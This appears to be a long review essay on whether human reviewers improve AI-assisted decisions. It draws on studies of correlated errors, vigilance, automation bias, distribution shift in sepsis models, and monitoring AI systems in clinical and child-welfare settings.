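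Using a question's content to decide whether a person or an AI should answer it looked more promising than using confidence, but on average it did not beat AI alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found that people were better at spotting social manipulation and everyday fraud, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work. Shi and colleagues turned these patterns into written instructions for a language model, which decided who should answer each question. This approach averaged about a point worse than AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. It gained 4.6 points on one set of questions about deception but lost 6.9 on cultural knowledge. The patterns from one group of tasks did not carry over well to another, so a hospital probably can't reuse routing rules from one specialty in another.

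A perfect selector needs the correct answers, which are available only after the fact. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, make the same point about complementarity, since a doctor can't use a record of past gains to decide whether to trust the AI or their own judgment on the patient in front of them. They suggest treating such a record as evidence that a way of working is reliable in general, much as a laboratory's past accuracy gives people a reason to accept its next result. But that evidence can go out of date when the AI or its users change.

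### When a team can beat both partners

Better routing rules might still do more, but only up to a mathematical limit. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studies every rule that combines two partners' answers and confidence levels into one answer. In the paper's model, the result depends on how strongly the partners' errors are correlated and how reliably each partner is more confident when right than when wrong.

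When the correlation between a person's mistakes and an AI's is above a certain level, no rule that uses confidence to combine their answers can beat the better of the two. They then disagree mostly on cases where both are unsure, so their confidence provides little help in choosing between them. Below that level, a gain is possible, but its size depends on how well each partner's confidence indicates whether its answer is right. An AI that reports low confidence in its doubtful answers can therefore be a better partner than a slightly more accurate one that is equally confident about everything.

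Guo and colleagues' simple formula for the critical correlation applies to two equally accurate partners who do little better than chance, so it can't provide a cut-off for an AI that is right 95% of the time. The limit also applies only to choosing between existing answers. A doctor who responds to a disagreement by ordering another test or talking to the patient again adds new information and can do better than any rule for choosing between those answers.

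Sharing advice raises a further problem when both partners rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them assesses the patient, a flag means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%. But if both are reacting to the same misleading blood test, the second flag adds almost no information, and a doctor who treats it as independent confirmation will be far too confident.

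Amin and colleagues build this mistake, which they call correlation neglect, into a mathematical model. The person and the AI each see some of the clues about an unknown quantity and estimate it. The person then combines the two estimates as if they had no clues in common, counting the shared clues twice. The key variable is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The results below assume that the person's own clues are as informative as the background knowledge everyone starts with. An AI with a strength of 2 has clues twice as precise as the person's.

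| Share of the AI's clues the person already has | AI advice helps the person | AI alone beats the person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | At any strength | Above a strength of about 2.6 |
| 60% | Above a strength of 0.4 | Above a strength of about 1.2 |
| 85% | Never | Above a strength of about 0.9 |

A team can beat both the person and the AI working alone only if, as the AI improves, its advice starts to help before the AI becomes good enough to work alone. At 60% overlap, the team does best when the AI's strength is between 0.4 and 1.2. A weaker AI misleads the person more than it informs them, and a stronger one does better without them. At 75% overlap, there is no longer a range where the team does best. At 85% overlap, the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone at a strength of 1, where the two are equally good.

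The model supports Emanuel's forecast that improving AI will eventually do better without the physician, as long as the two share some evidence and physicians do not get better at using AI. Emanuel blames physicians for rejecting good advice, but in this model they accept it and count the shared evidence twice. If they combined the evidence correctly, AI alone would never do better than the two together, because physicians could add whatever they knew that the AI did not. Training, or a display that separates new evidence from evidence the physician already has, could therefore keep the team ahead of AI alone for longer.

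The model assumes that AI improves only by collecting more clues, but a real system may also reason better from the same ones. Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves because the system keeps drawing on the same information. They say this no longer holds when the AI gains a new source, such as a camera in the examination room. Nobody has yet measured the overlap in a real clinic in a way that shows which row of the table applies.

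### A second AI as the reviewer

If a reviewer adds value by making different mistakes from the AI it checks, the reviewer could be a second AI instead of a person. A second AI can check every output within seconds, costs far less than three raters, and doesn't get tired. However, the two AI systems might miss the same errors.

People and AI made different mistakes on the test questions in Shi and colleagues' study. The correlation between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's was 0.60, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. Choosing perfectly between Sonnet's answers and Gemini's could raise accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0% to 74.9%, while choosing perfectly between Sonnet's answers and the human committees' could raise it to 79.1%. Gemini was slightly more accurate than the committees, but the committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors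 on seven of the eight sets of questions.

Gemini was still a useful check. It was right on about 24% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 37% for the committees. When Gemini disagreed with Sonnet and one of them was right, Gemini was right 44% of the time. The equivalent figure for the committees was 45%, so Gemini's objections were about as reliable as theirs. The committees caught more errors because they objected more often, but they also objected to more of Sonnet's right answers.

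These results come from one pair of models made by different companies, and stronger models than either now exist. A second copy of the same model would probably share more errors, and a model trained specifically to find faults might share fewer. With either kind of checker, someone or something must still decide which objections to accept.

People also lose their advantage if they see the AI's answer first. Raters who had read Sonnet's suggestions were right on only 20.6% of the cases Sonnet got wrong, slightly fewer than Gemini got right alone. An organisation that pays for human review because people make different mistakes should therefore collect reviewers' judgments before showing them the AI's answer. It should also withhold those judgments from the AI, since the customised GPT-4 in the physician trial tended to repeat diagnoses that physicians had already entered.

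Two models could answer every case, with people reviewing only the cases on which the models disagree. This would save a great deal of human time, but people would miss some errors they could have corrected. When both models get a yes-or-no question wrong, they give the same answer, so no person would review it. In all eight sets of questions, people correctly answered some questions that both Sonnet and Gemini got wrong.

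## Whether reviewers notice errors once errors are rare

A reviewer who could recognise an AI's mistake still has to notice it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about a third of Shi and colleagues' questions wrong, so people who compared their answers with the model's had plenty of errors to find. An AI good enough to make the JAMA argument pressing might be wrong in only one case in a hundred.

Reviewers miss many errors even when errors are common. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of them. Unlike in the GPT-4 trials, the physicians started from a finished AI answer,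 so this experiment tested review in the strict sense.

Because 22% of the drafts were wrong, those physicians had good reason to stay alert. Reviewers may catch an even smaller share of errors as AI improves, because people lose attention when they monitor something for a long time, miss rare things more often than common ones, and reasonably come to trust a system that is nearly always right.

### Attention over a long watch

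Research on sustained attention began with radar operators in the Second World War, who missed more signals the longer they watched. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the work that followed. In Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, people detected clearly fewer targets after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

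One experiment cited in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* found that detection fell by 15% over 30 minutes of a monotonous task. In demanding tasks, the decline can start within five minutes, according to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*.

Psychologists still disagree about whether people become worse at telling targets from other things or start to demand more evidence before they report one. Klein and Feltmate add that people may stop looking for a while, which would lower both correct detections and false alarms. A reviewer of AI outputs would then have a lower catch rate and a lower false override rate.

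These experiments resemble the work of a human on the loop, who watches a system and only occasionally has to act. They are weaker evidence about a human in the loop, who must respond to every output and can usually set the pace.

### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they have to respond to every image and can look for as long as they like. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. When they cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

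The effect also appears in professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The two settings differed in other ways, but the radiologists did worse in the hospital, where they believed real patients depended on them.

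People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they require more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became far more reluctant to report one (g = 1.80), but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets did not clearly change. Professionals were as susceptible as novices. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the true shift may be smaller than the pooled estimate.

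This reluctance also reduces false alarms. Evans and colleagues' radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, although that difference could be due to chance. If 100 of 10,000 mammograms showed cancer, radiologists performing at the clinic's rates would miss 18 more cancers than at the laboratory's rates but raise 693 fewer false alarms. The clinic's rates would do more harm overall if missing a cancer is more than about 39 times as harmful as a false alarm. A similarly reluctant reviewer of AI outputs will catch fewer errors but also spoil fewer right answers, so the rare-target effect weakens the case for review as a safeguard against disasters more than it weakens the case based on average accuracy.

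Whether people get feedback can change the direction of the effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted ambiguous items without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people began to include items they had previously excluded from it. A reviewer who seldom learns whether an objection was justified might start objecting to trivial flaws as real errors become rarer. In visual search, though, withholding feedback mostly weakens the usual effect without reversing it.

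People may miss rare targets largely because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter and regularly asked them whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when targets were rare. If this also holds for professionals, breaks and shorter sessions might help reviewers catch some of the errors they now miss without making them more suspicious of everything. But the participants were members of the public looking for a T among Ls, which is very different from finding a wrong drug dose in a fluent paragraph.

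### Trust in a good record

Even a rested reviewer with perfect concentration has a reason to check less when errors are rare. Suppose a careful check takes five minutes and finds 90% of errors, the AI is wrong 1% of the time, and each missed error makes an hour of extra work for the reviewer. Checking an output then saves the reviewer about half a minute on average, much less than the five minutes it takes. But if each missed error also harms patients and the hospital by the equivalent of 20 hours' work, the check saves them almost 11 minutes on average. Over 10,000 outputs, skipping every check saves 833 hours of work but lets through 90 errors that checking would have caught, with harm equivalent to 1,800 hours' work.

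Gérard Cachon argues in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that motivating workers to check an AI's output becomes more expensive as the AI improves. In the article's example, a bonus for each error found would have to equal about nine hours' pay to make checking worthwhile. If the AI were wrong only 0.1% of the time, the bonus would have to be about 93 hours' pay.

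In Lijo's model, each missed error loses someone ten hours. Even a worker who bears that whole loss misses errors in about 0.85% of tasks, whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 1%. Better AI saves checking time, but it doesn't make the finished work more accurate until it is good enough to go unchecked.

Trusting the AI too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. If the AI is wrong at least 8.5% of the time and the worker believes it is ten times more reliable than it is, each task looks about 12 minutes faster but takes 33 minutes longer once someone has dealt with the missed errors. Underestimating its reliability tenfold adds only seven minutes.

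Lijo also tested an AI reviewer on briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When he told it the drafts were ten times more reliable than they were, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. An AI doesn't get bored, so too much trust alone can lower the catch rate.

People seem to check a system's output more carefully when the system is less reliable. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI help. Those with a lower-quality AI were less likely to pick its recommended candidate automatically, according to Harvard D3. Older research on automation, summarised in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, found that people noticed more failures when a system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

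A good record also justifies less trust than it seems to. Twenty right answers in a row, as in the case Mello raised with Wachter, are still compatible with an error rate of nearly 14% at 95% confidence. Outputs that nobody checked carefully provide no evidence of accuracy. A reviewer who has stopped checking will find no errors, and may take this as a further reason not to check.

### What happened when physicians received wrong advice

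*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., *NEJM AI*, 2026) is the best-known trial of automation bias with a language model. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

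Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The physician's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages include the three cases that the researchers did not alter. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians with altered advice still put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with planted errors, though the errors often misled them.

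In the trial, 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from bad AI advice, even when using the AI was optional. The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. It also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied in *NEJM AI* that bad information misleads physicians whatever its source. An earlier experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, *Do as AI say* (2021), supports this. They gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Human experts had written all the advice, but some physicians were told that it came from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy about equally under either label. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, yet they followed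 it just as much. Reviewers' stated trust in a system may therefore be a poor guide to whether they will follow its advice.

The reply weakens the claim that AI makes people gullible in a special way, but it doesn't make review any safer. One AI system can give the same bad advice in thousands of cases, while a colleague who gives bad advice affects a few patients.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also propose a framework with four zones, defined by whether the physician or the AI is more accurate and by how much their errors overlap. An AI that is wrong in half its cases, as in the altered arm of Qazi's trial, probably belongs in a zone where the physician is more accurate. On the tasks in the JAMA argument, where the AI is more accurate, a physician can catch many of its errors only if the two tend to make different errors and the physician still checks the AI's output.

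### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

The same reviewer can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, though they seem like opposites. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes one way this can happen. People tend to expect automation to be perfect, so an error they notice can make them underestimate its reliability, while errors they miss don't reduce their trust.

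In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, saw an AI's answer with citations, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They failed to adopt the AI's answer in 36% of cases where they had been wrong and it was right, and gave up their own answer in 35% of cases where they had been right and it was wrong.

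A general instruction to be sceptical would affect both the cases where the AI is right and those where it is wrong. In this study, the physician was wrong and the AI right in 171 decisions, while the reverse was true in only 48. If the instruction made physicians ten percentage points more likely to keep their first answer, it would save about five right answers and lose about 17 corrections. An instruction to trust the AI more would improve average accuracy but let more of the AI's errors through. The better the AI, the more corrections general scepticism loses for each error it prevents.

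False overrides can also remain common when AI errors are rare. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. Pathologists using the AI gave the right diagnosis in 4,804 readings, or 91.3%. If both were judged by the same standard, the pathologists made 340 more errors than the AI alone and must have departed from at least 6.6% of its right answers. The trial set out to quantify the risk of automation bias, but its counts suggest that pathologists made more errors by rejecting the AI's right answers than by following its wrong ones. The counts also support Emanuel's assumption that the false override rate doesn't fall in step with the AI's error rate.

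### What has been tried

The evidence for the most obvious remedy, explaining the AI's answer, is poor. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the harm. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest why showing evidence alongside an answer can be risky.

| What the physician did | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support the AI |
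|---|---|---|
| Adopted the AI's right answer after being wrong | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Citations were useful overall because the AI was right more often when they supported its answer, but they were dangerous in the few cases where a wrong answer seemed well sourced. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously.

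Expertise offers some protection against AI errors. Xu and colleagues studied nearly 800 people using an AI for skin diagnosis. Explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered their accuracy by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

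The same study found that even physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. Asking for an independent judgment first should therefore help reviewers keep catching errors, but it has drawbacks. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored slightly higher, probably because the opinion was usually good. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the physicians answered first, yet they still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. Making an independent judgment on every case also takes about as long as doing the work without AI.

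Another approach is to show the AI's uncertainty, or to withhold its answer when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding low-confidence answers reduced the harm from wrong advice overall but led to more false negatives, which are usually more dangerous than false positives in cancer screening. Withholding also does nothing about errors the AI makes with high confidence.

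Many airports use a more direct method, inserting recorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the scans of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes this system. A screener who spots the planted threat learns at once that it was a test, and supervisors can identify screeners who miss too many. A hospital could plant wrong AI outputs in the same way, as long as it removed any missed errors before they reached a patient.

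People find more targets when extra ones are planted. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the rare-target effect, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. Those bursts also raised false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) planted enough targets in a simulated screening task to raise the apparent frequency of targets from 4% to 44%. Compared with having two people read every image, this increased both detections and false alarms, with no convincing improvement in distinguishing images with targets from those without. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial.

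In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered 50 planted targets among 250 ordinary searches. Students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. The benefit seemed to come more from making targets feel common than from the feedback. Feedback after every case might even backfire, since Caruso and colleagues associate it with a stronger tendency to miss rare targets.

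If an AI is wrong 1% of the time, a hospital would need to plant 100 errors among every 1,000 real outputs to make one in ten of the outputs reviewers see wrong. If planting errors raised the share of errors reviewers catch from 40% to 60%, but also raised the share of right answers they wrongly override from 5% to 8%, they would correct 20 more errors and spoil 297 more right answers in every 10,000 real outputs. Planting errors is therefore safer where reviewers can only flag an output for a second look than where they can override it themselves.

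The planted errors must also resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had people search for two letters, planting mainly helped them find the letter that was planted more often. A hospital can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about, and each new version of the AI may make different kinds.

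## Human judgment when conditions change

Many people defend human review as protection against errors that nobody expected. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI systems make more mistakes when cases differ from those in their training.
2. People who review the outputs notice that something is off.
3. Those people then decide better than the system does.

If all three are true, accuracy on ordinary cases understates a reviewer's value, and the JAMA argument could fail even on tasks where AI alone has a large lead. Plenty of evidence shows that models get worse in new conditions, but it is much less certain that reviewers notice when this happens.

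### How a model goes wrong in new conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model now handles and those its developers built and tested it on. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, trace it to changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behaviour. For example, a hospital might adopt a more sensitive blood test or take over some rural practices, or new payment rules might lead its doctors to record a diagnosis more often.

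In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model used antibiotics as one of its clues. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the warning partly repeated their own suspicion. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when it had only data from before patients received treatments or tests.

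If a second hospital installs the model and its doctors order antibiotics later, or give them routinely before surgery, the same clue appears at a different time or for a different reason. The same score then no longer indicates the same risk. The model's results did vary widely between evaluations. Researchers usually measure such models by the AUC, the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the first Epic model.

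Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022 and let each hospital tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the old version at all four. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. Michigan would miss more cases at Emory's threshold, and Emory would get more false alarms at Michigan's.

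The passage of time alone can also make a model less accurate. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period.

A fraud model can go out of date in a few weeks. Suppose a bank's model has learned to treat a customer's first large online order to a new address as suspicious. To use invented numbers, 1,000 payments a week fit this pattern in early 2020 and 200 of them are fraudulent, so the chance of fraud is 20%. Then shops close, and honest customers start ordering groceries and office chairs online. Now 10,000 payments a week fit the pattern and 200 are still fraudulent, so the chance is 2%. If the model keeps assuming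 20%, the bank will block thousands of honest customers.

Credit models can fail in the opposite direction. Many lenders let borrowers postpone payments in 2020, so someone who had just lost their job could have no missed payments on record and look like a safe borrower. Bank staff knew why customers were behaving differently, which makes the safeguard argument attractive.

### Altered and atypical cases

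Language models learn from a much wider range of material than a sepsis model does, so moving to a new hospital may affect them less. A more common worry is that they recognise a familiar type of problem and give the usual answer even when some detail makes it wrong. *MamaBench* (2026), a test on maternal and child health, checks for this with pairs of cases. Experts write one case, then change as few details as possible to make a different diagnosis correct. A model shows "diagnostic fixation" if it gets the first case right but repeats that diagnosis for the second.

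In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right option in 68 multiple-choice medical questions with "None of the other answers". All six models lost accuracy. DeepSeek-R1, one of two reasoning models in the study, fell from 93% to 84%, while Llama 3.3 fell from 81% to 43%. The clinical problems were unchanged, so the models had probably answered some of the original questions by recognising the right option. People may also find the altered questions harder, but the study had no human participants for comparison.

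Irrelevant details can change answers too. In *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi added a sentence about the patient's race and sex to 150 exam questions, and six mostly small or older models changed their answers 20% of the time. This evidence is weak because the added sentence sometimes clashed with the case. For example, it could introduce a 45-year-old before a question about a newborn.

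In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) tested both physicians and models on 100 questions they wrote, in which a familiar cue points to a wrong answer. In one question, the patient takes blood thinners, which can cause bleeding in the brain, but has no brain, so a bleed there is impossible. Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. The models were also overconfident, so their confidence would have been a poor guide to which answers a person should check.

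But Kim and colleagues designed their questions so that language models would get them wrong, and someone could presumably write 100 questions that physicians would get wrong. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% and the physicians averaged 36%.

The models in both 2025 studies are now well out of date. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) found that GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by about 5 points on a standard set of exam questions and by about 26 on a set that requires more reasoning. Newer models have therefore probably closed some of the gap that Kim and colleagues measured.

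Leading AI models failed on real patient cases in *ClinEdge* (2026), published in October. Clinicians selected cases containing a feature they expected to defeat pattern matching. Each case included medical images that the model had to interpret, and the correct answer came from what happened to the patient. The failures repeated across products from different companies, so a second AI might be a poor safeguard for such patients. Because the clinicians chose the cases for their difficulty, the results don't show how often such patients turn up in practice.

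Together, these studies support the premise that AI does worse on unusual cases. They provide less evidence that people do better on such cases, and much of that evidence comes from five physicians answering trick questions.

### Real and imagined broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that statistical rules predict people's behaviour better than expert judgment does. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) points out that his finding applies to problems with a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data. It argues that statistical rules win almost by definition on such problems, because the way researchers score the predictions favours them.

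Meehl also gave the best-known example of when to ignore the rule. Suppose a statistical model predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. However accurate the model is on average, anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg can safely predict that he will stay at home. Knowing one decisive fact that is missing from the model is enough, even for someone who is generally worse at prediction.

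People can use such facts fairly well. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), a review of forecasting experiments, describes one in which business students received rumours about future changes. The students made good use of correct rumours and quickly recognised incorrect ones. In other experiments, people used extra information but gave it too little weight, and didn't improve over time.

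But people also think they see special circumstances where there are none. The hiring managers and bail judges in the field studies presumably thought they had good reasons to make exceptions, but those exceptions generally led to worse results.

Suppose that a model is wrong whenever there is a broken leg and right otherwise. A reviewer recognises 90% of real broken legs but also wrongly reports one in 1% of ordinary cases. Broken legs normally occur in one case in 1,000, but they occur in one case in 20 after a shift, when many patients have something absent from the model's training data.

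| Per 10,000 cases | Normal times | After a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Real broken legs | 10 | 500 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 9 | 450 |
| Right answers the reviewer spoils | 100 | 95 |
| Net effect of review | 91 more errors | 355 fewer errors |

The same reviewer does harm in normal conditions but a lot of good after the shift. If all errors are equally serious, permanent review is worthwhile only when shifted conditions hold more than about a fifth of the time. Using the reviewer only after a shift would be better, but someone would have to notice the shift. The example assumes that the reviewer still recognises 90% of the model's errors while the model is failing, which may be too optimistic.

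### A heart-sound AI that got worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether reviewers notice when an AI begins to fail. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The others were 19 residents and 11 experienced physicians. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing.

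The researchers edited the advice so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, then 50% and finally 0%. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as a sign that something had broken. Half the participants saw the AI's advice before answering, while the other half had to answer first and could then revise their answer.

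Participants' final answers were right 81% of the time in the first block and 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI alone and must have overridden at least 9.5% of its right answers. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI. In the last block, all of the AI's advice was wrong, and participants rejected 58% of it, which made them a real safeguard compared with the AI alone.

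In all three blocks with a failing AI, participants' final accuracy was lower than people's accuracy without AI. This unaided accuracy comes from the first answers of the group that had to judge for themselves, and it did not clearly change from block to block. A hospital choosing between these reviewers and AI alone should therefore keep the reviewers, but if it knew the AI was failing, it would do better still to switch the AI off.

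Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, so few could have alerted the hospital. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. Automation bias may partly explain these low numbers, since participants had reason to expect a very accurate system.

Making a judgment before seeing the advice did not help. In the last block, participants who did so were right 52% of the time after seeing the advice, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. During the session, those who judged first lost confidence in their own first answers faster than they lost trust in the AI, even though those answers did not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants questioned their own judgment when they should have questioned the AI.

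The experiment was harsh in some ways. It is unusual for an AI to get every yes-or-no question wrong, and the decline took only 40 recordings. Nearly half the participants had no professional experience, although experience did not affect the results. The participants had no patient to examine and very little information beyond the recording. In a real clinic, a breathless patient with a supposedly normal heart might have made them suspicious.

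### Screeners who overrode wrong scores

Reviewers did much better in a real job studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool put a family in the highest-risk group, the screener needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation.

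A software fault sometimes made the tool read information about a family as zero, so it displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the screeners saw and the decisions they made.

Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. When a family's correct score was in the highest-risk group, screeners were about equally likely to investigate whatever score they saw. The investigations mostly supported the screeners' decisions. In the 11-to-15 range, social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

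The screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool placed in the highest-risk group, and still investigated 57% of those it placed there by mistake. A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from the correctly calculated score, which is itself only a prediction.

The screeners had evidence that did not depend on the tool. They knew what the caller had said, and they could open the county records, where the information the tool had misread was still correct. Participants in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound study had little to check the AI against except their own hearing. People are probably much better safeguards when they have a source of information that doesn't fail at the same time as the model. Reviewers lose that source if a hospital shows them only an AI's summary of the patient's record.

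The screeners had other advantages. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the county did not expect them to follow the score every time. The tool also gave no explanation that might have persuaded them to skip the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not separate the effects of these conditions, and they ask whether people who started the job after the tool arrived would do as well.

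Even these screeners don't seem to have discovered the fault. They corrected many of the scores one family at a time, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners might have found the cause if the tool had shown them the values it was using.

### One reviewer or a monitor across many cases

A reviewer can recognise a wrong output without realising that the system has become worse, because one person sees too few cases. Suppose an AI's error rate rises from 2% to 6%. A doctor who reviews 50 outputs a week will now see an average of three errors a week, up from one. But even at the old error rate, a doctor who caught every error would see three or more in about one week out of 13. If the hospital audited 1,000 outputs a week, it would find about 60 errors, up from 20, and chance alone would almost never produce such an increase.

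Auditing is slow and expensive because someone has to establish the right answer for each case. Monitoring a model's inputs and outputs is cheaper. In Allegheny County, routinely comparing how often each item was zero in live use with how often it was zero in the original data would probably have exposed the fault.

The pandemic allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. Before it, a fever in a hospital patient was a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but COVID-19 brought in many patients whose fever had a different cause. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained that the Epic model was producing too many alerts, and in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital switched them off. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts at Michigan and three other health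 systems.

| Days after first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 1 days before | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| 0 to 6 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 to 13 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
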